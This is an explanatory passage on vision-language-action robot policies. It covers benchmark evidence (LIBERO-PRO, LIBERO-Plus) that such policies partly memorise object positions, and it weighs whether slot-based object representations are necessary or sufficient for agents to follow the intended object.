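Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, use pretrained vision on a larger scale. A VLA starts as a network trained on images and text, then learns to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into robot movements, usually by imitating demonstrations. VLAs therefore provide little evidence about what agents learn from reward, but they are a good test of whether being able to recognize and name a bowl makes a policy follow it.

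Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes these scores largely to rote memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set. If the bowl is always in nearly the same place in the demonstrations, a policy can succeed by moving to that place. The coin at the end of a CoinRun level presents the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to move the object.

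According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the LIBERO-PRO test changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. Each result comes from 200 attempts, so a success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. A policy that has memorised an object's position should fail when the object moves, but a policy that follows the named object can also fail if the robot can't reach or grasp well in the new place. Recording where the gripper goes would distinguish these cases, because a policy with a memorised position should reach for the spot where the object used to be.

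*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) applies seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA, an early open model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version:

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
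| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

Changing the robot's starting position lowers the later model's score much more than changing the lighting or background. The bowl stays in the same place when the arm is moved, so a policy that only had to locate the bowl and go to it should still succeed. The low score suggests that the model had partly learned particular sequences of movement. It could also reflect a failure of control, if the model had no practice moving the arm from those positions.

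A policy can succeed with reworded instructions either by understanding them or by ignoring them and recognising the task from the picture. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% with reworded instructions in the group of tasks called Object and 53.2% in the group called Goal. In the Object tasks, the scene alone may be enough to identify the task. The Goal score is the better measure of how well this model understands language, because all the Goal tasks share one scene and only the instruction specifies the task.

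Scores have risen quickly since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% over all the changes, 2.1 points more than π0.5, the strongest earlier model it tested. It reached 96.2% with new starting positions, so the largest weakness in the table has almost disappeared on this benchmark. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent policy, which fell from 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO to 80.03% on 10,030 altered versions without further training. *RoboSeed* cautions that this result doesn't demonstrate understanding of all variations in language. The claim that VLAs only memorise positions is no longer true in general, but a high total score can still hide reliance on position in some tasks.

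Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for memorisation inside the network. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) is one of several recent works to use them on VLAs. Another, by Aiden Swann and colleagues, reports features that people can interpret and use to steer the robot. For the question of objects, it matters whether a feature is general or memorised. A general feature for a bowl should respond to bowls in many tasks and follow a bowl to a new place, whereas a memorised one might respond only at a certain moment of a certain demonstration. Steering alone doesn't settle this, because a feature that makes the arm move left could represent the movement rather than an object on the left.

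### Whether object structure is necessary

People who favour slots often cite the binding problem. A network that mixes the whole scene into one vector may encode red, blue, square and circle without encoding that the square is red. They conclude that a network needs a separate container for each object before it can have a concept of any object.

The saw detectors in CoinRun and the cheese channels in the maze network are evidence against this as a general claim. Both were ordinary convolutional networks that learned from reward, and editing the detectors changed behaviour in roughly the expected way. These networks do have containers of a sort, since each position in a convolutional layer has its own set of activations. Two saws in different places produce separate responses, so each saw's colour stays matched with its own position.

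Places are a poor substitute for objects when things move, though. As a saw crosses the frame, the response shifts from one position to the next, and nothing identifies it as the same saw. A slot carried over from the previous frame can do so. The comparison tasks also favour object structure, because networks that divided the image by place failed them after 2 million training steps. That is short for reinforcement learning, so the result shows that slots make such tasks easier to learn but doesn't rule out other networks learning them eventually.

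### Whether it is sufficient

Several of the failures above occurred in systems with objects built in. DLPWM reconstructed images well, but the arm that relied on it had trouble lifting a cube, and the robot with slots held its cube over the bin without letting go. Problems with particular encoders or cameras might explain these two failures, but they can't explain why the Pong agent followed its opponent's paddle even though it received exact, labelled positions for everything.

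With slots, too, the agent has to learn from reward which object to pursue. A good slot encoder gives the policy one slot for the coin and one for the end wall, but if the two always appear together, the agent still can't learn from reward which one matters. Studies of slots hardly test this because they place the target randomly during training, which already teaches the agent not to rely on position.

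Slots might still change whether the agent prefers the coin or the wall. In pixels, a wall is much larger than a coin, but each could fill one slot of the same size. In the simplest form of Brown and Young's model, a feature three times as salient as the coin takes 90% of the value. If slots made the two equally salient, the coin's share would rise from 10% to 50%, and the agent should approach moved coins more often. One could test this by training a slot-based agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, then moving the coin.
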